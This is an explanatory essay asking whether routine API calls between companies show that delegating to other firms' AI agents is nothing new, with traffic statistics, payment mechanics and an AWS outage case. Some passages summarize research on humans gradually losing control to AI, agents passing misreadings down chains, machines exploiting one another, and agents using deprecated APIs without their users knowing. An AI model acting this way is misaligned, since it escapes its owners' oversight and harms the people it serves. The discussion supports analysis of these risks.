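# Does the API economy show that delegation between different owners' machines is already routine?

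## What is the argument from existing APIs meant to prove?

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, in a fixed format published by its maker. Sending one of these requests is an API call. Many companies sell access to their programs through APIs, a trade known as the API economy.

A customer of a small web shop clicks "buy" at two in the morning. The shop's program sends the card details and the amount to a payment company, whose program charges the card and sends back a confirmation. The shop's program then sends a request to a messaging company to text the customer a delivery date. Because a sale has brought in more visitors than usual, the program also rents an extra server from a cloud company, following a rule the shopkeeper wrote months earlier. All of this happens while the shopkeeper is asleep and nobody at the other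 three companies is watching.

The owner of a machine is the person or company that runs it, sets its instructions and is responsible for it. All three calls here are cross-owner, because the sender and receiver have different owners, and unreviewed, because no person approves the particular request or its result. The shopkeeper did give a general approval earlier, when she wrote the rule and signed up with her suppliers. How much that approval covers will matter later.

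The shop sends a complete instruction to charge a card 40 dollars. The payment company has published a specification, a statement of which inputs its service accepts and what the service must do with them, so the receiving program seems to have nothing left to decide. This is closed delegation. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper sent another company's machine the message "get my stock to customers before the holiday and keep the cost down". The receiver would have to choose carriers, routes and packaging. This is open delegation, in which the sender specifies a result and the receiver must choose how to reach it. The part of the decision that the shopkeeper leaves to the receiver is its discretion. The most likely receiver for such a message is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools.

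The argument from existing APIs is meant to prove that handing work to another company's AI agent is nothing new, because machines with different owners already hand each other enormous amounts of work and nobody checks.

### The worry behind it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because firms and governments cannot run without human workers, who have wants and scruples of their own. If AI does the work instead, this unplanned steering disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to lose force as well. Competition encourages the change, since a firm that has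 people check every decision is slower than a rival that does not. They say people have already begun to hand decisions to machines on a small scale and will hand over more, so today's automated dealing does not by itself refute their account.

Part of the case is that each AI system can pursue the local goal someone set for it while the systems as a whole drift away from what people want. The case also includes a scenario from Critch and Russell in which automated firms come to prefer doing business with one another.

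The fear becomes quite specific when the agents have different owners. Suppose a supermarket's agent, instructed to cut the cost of vegetables, engages a wholesaler's agent to find supplies. The wholesaler's agent, instructed to protect the wholesaler's margin, passes the transport on to the agent of a trucking company that wants full trucks. (Passing on a received task, or part of one, is sub-delegation.) Within a season, the growers too small to fill a truck have lost their buyer. Each owner can inspect its own agent and find that it followed its instructions, and no owner wanted the growers to lose their buyer.

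In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe how a chain like this could go wrong even when every owner means well. They borrow from organization theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For a current AI model, they suggest, the zone includes nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. When A delegates to B and B to C, a small misreading of what A wanted can therefore pass down the chain, with each agent "acting as an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They propose building agents that sometimes stop and ask the delegator or a human what the request means.

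Both works reason about what could happen, and Jedlička (2026) doubts the larger forecast. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organize, refuse or fight back. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The web shop seems relevant here because companies have apparently chosen for years to let their machines delegate work to other companies' machines.

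### Two conclusions from one fact

People draw two different conclusions from the web shop, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first is a prediction, aimed at the adoption skeptic, who doubts that firms will let their machines hand work to other firms' machines without review. The argument against this skeptic goes as follows.

1. Companies already let their programs hand work to other companies' programs without review.
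2. They do so because it is faster and cheaper than having people check, and because the results are reliable enough.
3. Handing work to another company's AI agent will bring comparable savings, with results that are reliable enough for the work in question. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
4. So companies will hand work to other companies' AI agents without review.

How much of the argument one needs depends on how much the skeptic denies. Premise 1 is enough against someone who thinks no sane business would let machines deal with each other unattended. Cyrano (2025) uses it this way in *Dealing with Daemons through Algorithmic Contracts*. He asks whether at least one human must consent to a transaction, answers "Nope", and points to trading algorithms that deal with each other all day without waiting for approval. He calls transactions between machines "legally binding, economically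 profitable, and quite commonplace".

A more careful skeptic accepts all that but doubts premise 3. The premise is a forecast about the price and reliability of agents, and the number of API calls is weak evidence about either. OODA Loop's *Multi-agent AI is the new microservices*, a brief of an opinion piece, raises a partly similar doubt. It warns against "mistaking a useful pattern for an inevitable future", arguing that most companies will take on the complexity of many cooperating agents long before they have a problem that calls for it. The warning is about multi-agent designs generally, including those within a single company, but it also applies to agents with different owners. Jedlička goes further, arguing that people may turn against a technology for reasons that have little to do with its price.

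The second conclusion is a reassurance from the novelty skeptic, who doubts that delegation between AI agents raises any problem that existing practice has not met.

1. Companies already let their programs hand work to other companies' programs without review.
2. This does little harm, or else contracts, law and engineering practice keep the harm within bounds.
3. Handing work to another company's AI agent resembles an API call in every respect that bears on the harm, or on whether those safeguards work. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
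4. So handing work to another company's AI agent is harmless, or already governed.

Both arguments start from the same fact, but they rely on different similarities between APIs and agents. The prediction that agents will be adopted requires only that they appeal to buyers for the reasons that APIs do. The reassurance requires evidence that agents go wrong in the same ways as APIs. A person can consistently accept the prediction and reject the reassurance. That combination ought to trouble anyone who takes Kulveit and colleagues seriously, because it means that delegation to agents will spread with safeguards that were built for APIs.

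Cyrano, who states the precedent most clearly, holds roughly that position and is not reassured by the precedent. He says that machine trade is commonplace, but that the machines are getting smarter and will soon write more sophisticated contracts. He expects them to exploit one another where they can. He imagines deals that used to take months closing in minutes while "the systemic risks begin to pile up" and the humans nominally in charge "just smile and nod".

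The two arguments are also in some tension. One obvious reason to use an agent instead of a plain API is that the buyer doesn't have to spell out the task. The more this convenience drives adoption, the less the new traffic resembles the old. Google uses this contrast to promote the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which it launched in April 2025 as a common standard for agents from different makers to find each other and exchange tasks. "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous," Google wrote in *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, a post for the protocol's first birthday. ("Deterministic" means always giving the same output for the same input.) Google has a product to promote, so it has good reason to play up the difference. But anyone who doubts that agent delegation is new still has to explain why customers would want it if it doesn't differ from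 what APIs already offer.

### What the API economy covers

Either end of a cross-owner request can be an AI agent, or neither, or both. That gives four cases.

| | The receiver is a specified service | The receiver is an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The caller is a fixed program** | The web shop's program charges a card | A laboratory's nightly script sends a protein sequence to an agent that picks the prediction method |
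| **The caller is an AI agent** | A salesperson's agent buys data from a paid API | A hiring manager's agent asks other companies' agents to find candidates |

The API economy, as it has existed for years, fills the top left cell. It is direct evidence about that cell and no other.

An agent that buys data is a small step from existing APIs. Fortune (2026) reports on AgentCash, a service from a start-up founded by Sam Ragsdale that helps AI agents pay for premium APIs. Ragsdale expects agents to bring tens of millions of ordinary consumers into a market so far limited to a fairly small pool of developers. He favors payment by blockchain, though Fortune notes that people have tried blockchain micropayments for years without much success. Only the buyer's machine has changed here. The seller's machine still receives a request in a fixed format and does what the specification requires.

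A company can let its own machine decide what to buy without delegating any judgment to the seller's machine. In the opening example of the newsletter *Machines that decide, negotiate, and pay #94*, a cloud workload spikes at 3:47 in the morning, and software compares three providers, picks the cheapest capacity, signs and pays without a person approving the purchase. The newsletter rightly distinguishes this from an automatic payment, where a human decided once that the service was worth the price. It compares the first to an investment manager and the second to a thermostat. But that distinction, which some writers rely on, is the wrong one for this question because it concerns only how much the buyer's machine decides. The company in the example bought an ordinary, specified product from another owner's machine and did not ask that machine to use its judgment.

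In such a case, the receiver must be an agent. Google's example is FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A user gives it a sequence, and it chooses among several prediction models depending on the molecule and adjusts its settings according to how confident the predictions are. The caller need not be an agent. AMIS's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent) is not about AI* points out that nothing in the protocol is specific to AI, and that conventional programs can send tasks over it just as easily. The laboratory script in the table is therefore a hypothetical customer that the protocol would allow.

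The hiring example comes from Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. A manager tells an agent what sort of engineer the company wants, the agent finds candidates through other, specialized agents, and after the interviews another agent helps with background checks. Because this is a vendor's illustration, it shows little beyond what the designers had in mind. Anthropic's Project Deal, which *Machines that decide, negotiate, and pay #94* summarizes, was closer to a real trial. Agents acting for 69 employees negotiated over the employees' belongings and closed 186 deals. Those agents acted for different people, but they bargained inside one company's closed marketplace and were trading with each other more than delegating.

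When an agent makes the call, a company must decide how far to trust its own machine, and when an agent receives the call, how far to trust someone else's. The web shop is only an analogy for the second case, and both starred premises depend on how good that analogy is.

### The claim as engineers make it

Many people say that traffic between agents is ordinary software integration. Most say it in passing while advising other programmers on which tools to use, and few are thinking about companies losing control.

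*A2A Protocol = Agents sending prompts to other agents*, a short newsletter post, is typical. It describes A2A as "just HTTP with extra structure", HTTP being the standard that web browsers and servers use to exchange messages. The post goes through the parts of the protocol (how agents advertise themselves, message format, live updates, login, task status) and finds an older equivalent for nearly all of them. This seems right as a description of the protocol, but it covers how messages are formatted and delivered, not what they contain. As the post's title indicates, they contain prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language.

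*Is this just distributed computing re-packaged for AI?* also calls A2A a retread of older technologies for connecting programs across a network. The remark came up in the author's debate with Google's chatbot and led him to run an experiment. *The Multi-Agent Stack Is Replaying the Microservices Tooling Cycle* (2026) denies that the industry is "building something completely new" and likens agents to microservices, the small programs into which companies split a large application. It concedes that agents and services are not identical, but defends the likeness between their surrounding tools, such as those for identity, monitoring and approvals.

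A longer treatment, *A2A Innovative Protocol or Redundant Layer?*, by the pseudonymous Verum Intelligentia, compares code for an A2A agent with code for an ordinary API to show that the protocol adds little. The argument depends heavily on its example, an "inventory agent" that takes a product code, returns the number in stock, and rejects any other request as an unknown action. It contains no language model and has no discretion, so it belongs in the same cell as the card payment even though it is called an agent. The post is persuasive for that kind of task. It also lists situations where A2A might be useful, including long-running tasks and finding agents outside one's own network, where agents with other owners would be.

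API Evangelist, a site about the API business, accepts that the A2A protocol fits existing API infrastructure but calls the protocol "a governance surface as much as an integration one". A company that delegates a task through A2A does not see how the receiving agent works.

*Agents Are Still Just Software* makes the fullest case that agents are ordinary software. It defines an agent as a process that receives a message, does some work and emits another message, and notes that IBM's definition would also cover a cron job, a program that a computer runs on a timer. It concludes that "Agents = services", and that "you'll be fine" if you treat agents like microservices, with contracts, retries, measurements and budgets. Much of this advice is sound. Agents that call each other in a circle, for example, will deadlock exactly as older programs did, and engineers know what to do about it. But the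 running example is one company's customer-service bot, split into several agents with the same owner, who can read every log and rewrite any part. The post also tells readers to expect made-up output and to add "validator agents or human review before an AI refunds $1 million by accident", and a company that has a person review the refund is no longer making an unreviewed call.

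## How much work do companies' programs already hand to other companies' programs?

Companies let their computers order goods from one another long before anyone spoke of an API economy. Under electronic data interchange (EDI), which spread from the 1970s, a retailer's stock program sends a purchase order straight to a supplier's computer in an agreed layout. In 1979 the American National Standards Institute set up a committee, X12, to write common layouts for the United States, and the United Nations followed in 1987 with an international set called EDIFACT. The X12 purchase order, document number 850, has fixed places for the item, the quantity and the price. The supplier's computer can answer with an 855, which accepts the order, rejects it or lists changes. People at both companies had to agree on these details and test the connection before the first order went through.

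Around 2000, software companies tried to remove some of that labor with web services, which carried such messages over the ordinary internet in shared formats. Some also hoped to automate the search for suppliers. In September 2000, Ariba, IBM and Microsoft announced UDDI, a public directory where companies would describe their services so that other companies' programs could find and call them. It never became the marketplace its founders imagined, and the companies running it closed the public directory in January 2006.

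The commercial APIs that did catch on left the choice of supplier to people. Amazon began renting out storage and servers through APIs in 2006. Twilio, whose APIs send text messages and place phone calls, dates from March 2008, according to its *Form 10-K*, a yearly filing with the American securities regulator. Stripe opened its payment API to the public in 2011. A programmer reads the documentation, picks a supplier, signs up and writes the calls, and then the program runs on its own. The adoption skeptic therefore has to explain away a practice that is decades old, but one in which a person usually picked the other company in advance.

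### What the companies count

Stripe reports more than 500 million API requests a day, an average of nearly 5,800 a second. Stripe's customers are businesses, so this figure comes close to measuring how often one company's program gives work to another's. If Stripe employees spent ten seconds checking each request, about 58,000 of them would have to be working at all times, so they clearly don't check each one.

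One sale can take several requests, and some requests only look something up, so a count of requests is not a count of payments. Many of the payments also began with a shopper clicking "buy", so a person approved the purchase, though not the message that the shop's program then composed. Subscriptions are a clearer example of delegation because they normally renew without anyone clicking anything. Stripe manages more than 200 million active ones.

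In the announcement of its 2025 annual letter, Stripe says that more than 5 million businesses use it, directly or through other platforms, and that they generated $1.9 trillion in volume that year, up 34% from 2024. The dollar figure is a poor measure of delegation because it counts the money moved, and what the businesses delegated was the work of moving it. Averaged over 5 million businesses, Stripe's requests come to about a hundred per business per day, so the amount any one owner delegates is more modest than the dollar total suggests.

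Twilio's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.99 billion messages, 1.07 billion calls and 75.1 billion emails during Cyber Week, the shopping week around Black Friday. These are deliveries, and Twilio doesn't say how many API requests they took. Some of the emails will have come from campaigns that marketing employees wrote and launched by hand, because Twilio also sells an email tool that requires no programming.

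Twilio's pricing is better evidence. The company had over 402,000 active customer accounts at the end of 2025, and it earns its messaging and voice revenue mainly by usage. A customer's program therefore adds to the bill as it runs, and the customer has accepted in advance that nobody will approve individual purchases.

The largest count comes from Salesforce (2026), which sells software for keeping customer records. It processed nearly 1 trillion API calls "across Core products" in the quarter that ended on April 30, 2026. That is about 11 billion a day, more than twenty times Stripe's figure, but it is weaker evidence because Salesforce does not break it down by caller. If a retailer's billing program corrects a customer's address in the retailer's own Salesforce account, the request goes from the retailer's machine to Salesforce's, so it is cross-owner by definition, but the retailer is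 only updating its own records. The total may also include calls that Salesforce's products make to each other.

### What the 57% is a share of

Cloudflare, a company that forwards requests between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks, published the most quoted statistic about APIs. According to its *2024 API Security & Management Report*, successful API requests made up 57% of the dynamic traffic that Cloudflare processed from October 2022 to August 2023. Dynamic traffic is content that changes with the user, the time or the place. People quote the figure as 57% of all internet traffic, and Cloudflare's own download page also drops the qualifications and says "Internet traffic".

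Other percentages from the same network look similar but measure something else. Molteni's *Landscape of API Traffic* gives an earlier API share. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports Cloudflare's bot share, which counts automated visitors of every kind, and TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites another bot share.

| Figure | What Cloudflare counted | As a share of | Period |
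|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (Molteni) | API calls | All successful requests, leaving out identified bots | First week of December 2021 |
| 57% (Cloudflare) | Successful API requests | Dynamic traffic | October 2022 to August 2023 |
| 57.5% (Osmonbekov) | Requests from bots | Requests for web pages | June 2026 |
| 35.49% (TechnologyChecker) | Requests from bots | All web requests | July to September 2026 |

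The 54% and 57% shares have different denominators, so the increase does not show a trend. For 2024, Cloudflare said only that "more than half" of dynamic traffic was API-related and that much of this was automated. In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) added a live chart of the API share of dynamic traffic, so anyone can now track that share using a constant definition.

Cloudflare labels a request as API traffic if the response is in JSON or XML, two formats that programs use to exchange data. The label therefore doesn't show who made the request or who owns the machines.

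### How much passes between companies

Molteni's 2021 data put a rough ceiling on the share of API calls in which one company's program hands work to another's. Software normally labels its requests to identify itself, and Molteni sorted API calls by that label. Browsers made about 38% of the calls, other labeled software made 56%, and the remaining 6% had no label. A browser call usually means that a page is fetching its own contents. For example, when someone opens a newspaper's site, the page's code requests the latest headlines from the newspaper's server, and no second company does any work.

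Clients other than browsers make 62% of API calls, or about a third of all requests in Molteni's count. They include phone apps, watches, sports equipment and games, many of which call their own makers' servers. Calls between two companies' programs are therefore probably well under a third of all requests, but the data do not show the exact share.

The ceiling could also be too low, because Molteni left out identified bots, some of which work for companies, and because a checkout page in a shopper's browser may call a payment company directly. The count also excludes cross-owner calls to companies that don't use Cloudflare, and most calls between programs inside a single company. Those internal calls would belong in any count of API calls worldwide, and including them would lower the cross-owner share further.

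Some of the traffic passes between owners. Banking's API traffic grew 70% in 2021, the fastest growth of any industry on Cloudflare's network. Molteni connects the growth in finance with new platforms that gather a customer's accounts from different providers, which they can do only by calling those providers' APIs. Molteni also describes Shippo, a service that lets an online shop's software order a delivery, print the label and track the parcel, work that a clerk might once have arranged by phone.

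### Counting calls is not counting decisions

An accounting program that checks a company's bank balance every thirty seconds makes just over a million API calls a year. If the company also hires a consultant that year to decide which of its warehouses to close, the consultant makes no API calls but has a great deal of discretion, while the bank's computer has none.

A lot of real API traffic consists of simple requests for information, such as balance checks. GET, the command for reading data, made up 44.4% of the API calls in Molteni's data. POST, which sends data for the server to act on, made up 53.4%, but programmers also use it for simple requests for information. The number of calls also depends on how engineers build software. Molteni notes that a page that once needed a single request may now need many API calls. Traffic can therefore grow without any new delegation.

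So the volume of API calls shows that companies are willing to let a certain kind of request run unattended. It doesn't measure how much judgment they have already given away, and a trillion calls a quarter are no better evidence of that than a million.

### Agents that call services, and agents that call agents

AI agents are now making more of these calls. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that reach Stripe through its command-line tool, a program that developers use by typing instructions, typically while building or testing something. Osmonbekov repeats the figure as 70% of Stripe's "commands used to access data through an API", which readers could easily mistake for 70% of everything Stripe handles. Banna doesn't give the agents' share of the 500 million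 daily requests.

Agents also account for nearly 40% of the traffic to Stripe's documentation, and Banna says this is because they are building software. If so, much of the software they write is traditional. An agent might write a web shop's checkout code in an afternoon, and that fixed program could then charge cards for years.

In other cases, agents seem to be making the calls in daily business. At Alpaca, a brokerage that customers' programs use through an API, agents' share of monthly API calls appears to have risen from single digits in the last quarter of 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026, though Osmonbekov's wording is loose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of giving AI models access to tools. Salesforce says that more than 1 million people were actively using the MCP connection for Slack, its workplace messaging service, within six weeks of the connection's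 launch. That figure doesn't measure how often their agents made calls.

Broader claims about agent traffic deserve suspicion. Banna writes that "agent traffic surpassed human traffic on the internet for the first time", apparently referring to the Cloudflare measurement in the table. But Cloudflare compared only requests for web pages, and it counted all bots, including search engines' crawlers and many other programs that no one would call agents. It found that AI bots made on average only 4.2% of page requests over 2025. "For the first time" is also doubtful, because non-AI bots already made more page requests than humans at the start of that year.

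HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year. Osmonbekov cites this figure without giving the starting level, and growth that large usually starts from a tiny base.

In the Stripe and Slack examples, the receiving machine still provides a specified service. Stripe gives agents access through its command-line tool and an MCP server, and the summary of Bu and Rajpurkar in *Developer keynote* refers to "deterministic tools so agent actions are predictable and auditable". The calling agent has the discretion, sometimes more than its owner realizes. In the experiments that Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* describes, agents used older Stripe APIs against the company's recommendations without their users knowing, so the problem was whether users could trust their own machines.

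There is little evidence of agents handing work to other companies' agents. Khozema Shipchandler, Twilio's chief executive, writes in his annual report letter that agents coordinating with other agents is "starting to happen on our platform right now", but he gives no number and says that most organizations are stuck in pilots. Salesforce has counted 3.8 billion "agentic work units", its own measure of what agents have done on its products, but the total does not show whether another company's agent requested any of them. Stripe's founders, who would profit from a boom in agents that shop, call the idea "overhyped too early in some corners", Payments Dive reports. PitchBook, a market research firm, estimates in Osmonbekov's article that only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that could plausibly go to agents goes to them today, and the estimate doesn't separate out work that passes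 between different owners.

Businesses already let their machines give work to other companies' machines unattended when the sender can state the whole task in advance. They accepted this closed delegation for purchase orders decades ago, and they now accept it for payments, messages and rented servers. Stripe's daily requests are enough to show that adoption skeptics are wrong to think no sensible business would do this, whatever share of internet traffic passes between different owners' machines.

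## Why can an API call run without human review, and where does it fail?

When the web shop charges a customer's card 40 dollars at two in the morning, both companies' programs follow decisions that people made weeks or years earlier. Tracing one charge from sign-up to final settlement shows who made each decision and when.

### One $40 charge

Most of the review happens before the first sale. The shopkeeper accepts the payment company's contract, which sets the fee and assigns the cost of contested payments. The payment company checks who she is and issues an API key, a long secret string that identifies her shop in every request. Her programmer writes the code and tests it with pretend money. The sample requests in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and in the documentation of Adyen, another payment company, run in test mode. Once the test charges work as expected, the programmer swaps the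 test key for a live one, and from then on nobody approves individual charges.

The request has only a few fields. Adyen's sample includes the shop's account, the shop's reference for the order, and the amount in the currency's smallest unit, so 40 dollars becomes 4000. By the time of sale, the customer has chosen the goods and the shopkeeper has set the price, so the program only copies the total into a field whose format Adyen's engineers have already defined. If a programmer converted dollars to cents twice, the customer would be charged $4,000, and nothing in the format would prevent it. But the programmer could see the mistake in a single test charge, and one correction would fix every later charge.

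Square, also a payment company, describes a charge that goes through just before the connection drops, so the confirmation never reaches the shop. The shop can't tell this apart from a charge that never happened. If the program resends the request and the first charge went through, the customer pays twice. If it doesn't resend and the charge failed, the shop ships the goods without being paid. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* points out that even two computers exchanging messages have this problem.

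Payment companies use an idempotency key to prevent a repeated request from charging a card twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. The shop's program generates a random string for each charge and attaches it to the request. In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns the same response to any repeat, without charging the card again. If the repeat has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

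Stripe's engineers chose these rules, including the one that lets Stripe delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old. After that, a repeat counts as a new charge. The shop's programmer chose how long the program keeps retrying and whether each retry reuses the key. If the program creates a new key for each retry, the customer can still pay twice.

The customer's bank makes the only decision that has to wait for the sale. Its program accepts or refuses the charge within a second or so, using rules the bank's staff wrote earlier. The payment company may also run its own fraud check. The shop then receives a status code, a number from a standard list. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean the request was faulty or refused, and those in the 500s mean something broke on the receiving side. The programmer has already decided what the shop does in each case, such as asking for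 another card after a refusal.

Some results arrive later. A bank debit can take days to clear, and when it does, the payment company notifies the shop through an API call in the opposite direction. The shop's program then releases the parcel, again following a rule the programmer wrote.

Every day or week, accounting software reconciles the shop's accounts by comparing the money that reached its bank account with the orders in its records. Nearly every line matches. A bookkeeper reviews only the lines that don't, such as a second $40 payment without a second order, and does so after the customer has been charged.

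The customer can still ask her bank, weeks or months later, to reverse a charge she doesn't recognize. The bank typically takes the money back from the shop while the two sides submit evidence, and a person at the shop may have to find the delivery record. The card networks decided long ago which evidence counts and who bears the loss.

One early review can cover a million charges only if every later charge runs the way the tested one did. Lane (2026), in *Agents Should Write Code to Integrate, Not Infer It at Runtime*, therefore thinks that an AI agent should write the integration code once, a person should read and test it, and the company should then run it without a language model. His example is a program that fetches data from the design tool Figma. If a model interprets Figma's response on each run, it won't always interpret it the same way.

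Lane gives no figures on how often models misread such responses, and a good model may do so rarely. But his argument about review doesn't depend on the rate. A fixed program handles the same input the same way every time, so one check is enough for that input, whereas one run of a language model is only a sample of what it might do.

### What a specification can promise

All this relies on a specification, but documentation can omit a lot and still count as one. Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, set a stricter standard in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992). Each operation has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which the receiver must then bring about. In the usual notation, {P} A {Q} means that if P is true when operation A starts, A will finish with Q true.

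For the card charge, P might be that the key is valid, the card details are complete and the amount is a positive whole number of cents. Q might be that either the card has been charged exactly that amount once and the response contains a receipt number, or the card has not been charged and the response gives the reason. A refusal by the bank is therefore a correct result. If P is false, the receiver does not have to make Q true. This settles which company is responsible for a bug. The shop must fix its program if P was false, and the payment company must fix its own if P was true and Q was not.

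Preconditions and postconditions don't cover everything a customer relies on. In *Making Components Contract Aware* (1999), Beugnard, Jézéquel, Plouzeau and Watkins distinguished four levels of contract between pieces of software.

| Level | What the contract fixes | For the $40 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The form of requests and responses | The amount is a whole number and the currency is a three-letter code |
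| Behavior | Preconditions and postconditions | A success code means that the card has paid $40 once |
| Synchronization | What happens when requests overlap or depend on each other's order | Two simultaneous requests with the same idempotency key lead to one charge |
| Quality of service | Speed, availability and similar measures | The service answers within two seconds and is available 99.99% of the month |

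Beugnard and colleagues arranged the levels by how negotiable they are. Customers don't negotiate over whether the amount is a whole number, but a large customer may pay extra for faster answers. Commercial APIs often define their syntax in a form that programs can check. They usually explain behavior in ordinary English with examples, and programmers fill the gaps by experiment. Some documentation also covers synchronization. For example, Stripe explains that if a request conflicts with another running at the same time, Stripe saves no result and the shop can retry.

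A call can satisfy all four levels and still do the caller serious harm. The mistaken $4,000 charge would satisfy them, because the payment company did exactly what the shop's program asked. The Quoine trades of 2017 also did, because programs on a Singapore exchange followed their code when they traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. A specification covers the request, so somebody has to check separately that the request matches what the owner wants. For a card charge, the programmer can check this once, during testing.

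Suppliers usually cover quality of service in a separate document, the service-level agreement (SLA). Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will be available 99.99% of the month, which allows about four and a half minutes of failure. If they miss the target, they owe the customer a credit, typically ranging from 10% of the month's bill for that service to the whole bill for very long failures. Customers normally have to claim the credit, and the supplier deducts it from a later bill.

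The credit depends on the customer's bill, not their losses. If a shop pays $300 a month for its database and misses $5,000 of sales during an outage, it gets $30 back at the 10% rate. An SLA gives the supplier some reason to avoid failures and gives customers a number for comparing suppliers, but it offers little protection against losses like these.

### What it costs not to look

Companies leave calls unreviewed because looking at them costs more than the mistakes do. The expected cost of going unreviewed is

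n · p · [(1 − d) · L + d · r]

where n is the number of calls, p is the share that go wrong, d is the share of errors that somebody detects later, L is the loss from an undetected error, and r is the cost of repairing a detected one. Multiplying n by p gives the number of errors. The bracket gives the average cost of an error, because a share 1 − d of them cost L and the rest cost r.

In an invented example, a shop makes a million charges of $40 and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, go wrong. Reconciliation and customer complaints reveal 99% of these errors, which cost $2 each to correct. The other ten cost $40 each. The total cost is $1,980 plus $400, or $2,380.

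If a clerk at $30 an hour spent thirty seconds checking each charge before it went out, a million checks would take about 8,300 hours and cost about $250,000. Even if the clerk caught every error, the shop would pay a hundred times as much to prevent the errors as they would have cost. If nobody ever noticed an error, the loss would be $40,000, still far less than the clerk's wages. With the other figures unchanged, checking every charge would pay for itself only if the error rate reached about 10.5%.

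The shop pays for the review at the start. If a programmer spends 100 hours on the integration at $80 an hour, that costs $8,000. Compared with checking every charge by hand, the integration pays for itself after about 32,000 charges. A company that wants something done only once gets no such saving, because it has no later calls to spread the cost over.

The formula works well for card charges because L is small and p is steady. The amount on the request caps the direct loss, and a fixed program that made few errors last month will usually make few this month. But if a faulty update makes every charge wrong for a day, the shop has about 2,700 errors. At the same average cost of $2.38 each, they cost about $6,500, more than twice the normal cost of a whole year. This is why programmers add spending caps, limits on the number of requests per minute, and alarms that alert someone when the totals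 look odd.

Security failures fit the formula much less well. Akamai's *API Security Impact Study* (2026), a survey of 1,840 security professionals, found that 87% of respondents' organizations had at least one API security incident in the previous year. Those affected averaged 3.5 incidents that together cost $700,000, or about $200,000 per incident. These figures are only rough evidence about calls between different companies, because Akamai sells API security, respondents estimated the costs themselves, and many of the APIs serve only a company's own staff and customers. But even if the cost estimate is ten times too high, an incident costs hundreds of times more than a lost $40 charge.

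### Depending on what nobody promised

Even a careful specification leaves some behavior undefined, and customers' programs come to rely on that behavior. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an API has enough users, each behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, regardless of what the documentation guarantees. *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020) illustrates this with hash tables, a common way of storing data. Programming languages typically don't guarantee the order in which a hash table lists its contents. Programmers write code that relies on the order they see, and it breaks when a new version of the language changes that order.

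The same thing could happen to the web shop. Suppose the payment company has always listed refunds newest first, though its documentation doesn't mention the order. The shop's program takes the top entry and emails the customer that her refund is on its way. Then the payment company's engineers start sorting by amount because it is faster, and the shop emails customers about other people's refunds. The payment company has kept every promise it made, and each response has the right format.

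Lane expects broken tests to alert the customer when a supplier changes its API. They probably will if the supplier renames a field. They are much less likely to if the supplier reorders the refund list, since programmers rarely write tests for an ordering they haven't noticed they rely on. The early review covers only what the reviewer thought to check.

Here the failure does come from incomplete specification, and engineers can partly remedy it. The supplier can document more, or release changes under a new version number while keeping the old version running. For example, when a request is retried after an error on Stripe's side, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved error, while version 2 tries to finish the work. A programmer can read about the difference before switching, and a shop that doesn't switch keeps the behavior it tested.

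### When the supplier fails

Even a completely specified API call fails if the supplier's service is down. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in Northern Virginia, a region on which many other services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that keeps DynamoDB's internet address pointing to working machines.

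One program, the Planner, draws up lists of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish these lists independently, so that one copy can fail without harm. Each copy checks that its list is newer than the current one, but only once, before it starts publishing.

That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it was working, another Enactor published a much newer list, which the slow one then overwrote with its old list. The faster Enactor ran its routine cleanup and deleted the old list because it was many generations out of date. But the old list was now live, so DynamoDB's address no longer pointed to any machine. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to publish a correction, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

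DynamoDB was reachable again by 2:40 a.m., but the trouble had already spread to other AWS services. The system that launches new servers has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, and those checks relied on DynamoDB. As the checks failed, the system gradually stopped treating the machines as available. Customers who requested new servers received an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the machines were still there. If the web shop had used this region, its rule for renting an extra server would have failed that night, but its existing servers would have kept running.

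The return of DynamoDB didn't fix this, because so many machines needed to reconnect at once that attempts timed out and the system queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart equipment until 5:28 a.m. Further problems with network connections and the software that distributes traffic continued into the afternoon. The whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours.

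The effects went well beyond Northern Virginia, though AWS's account doesn't include the number of customers affected. People who called companies that use AWS's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. Customers of its Redshift database in every AWS region temporarily couldn't log in the usual way, because a defect made Redshift depend on a service in Northern Virginia. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

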